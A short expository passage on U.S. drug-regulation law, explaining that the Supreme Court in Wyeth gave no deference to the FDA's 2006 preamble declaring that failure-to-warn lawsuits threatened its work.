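The panel could add or remove official checks, but only the legislature should be able to take away a right to sue. In the introduction to a 2006 regulation, the FDA declared that lawsuits over drug warnings threatened its work. It had given the public no chance to comment on the question and did not properly explain why it had abandoned its long-standing view that such lawsuits complemented its work. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court gave the declaration no deference.
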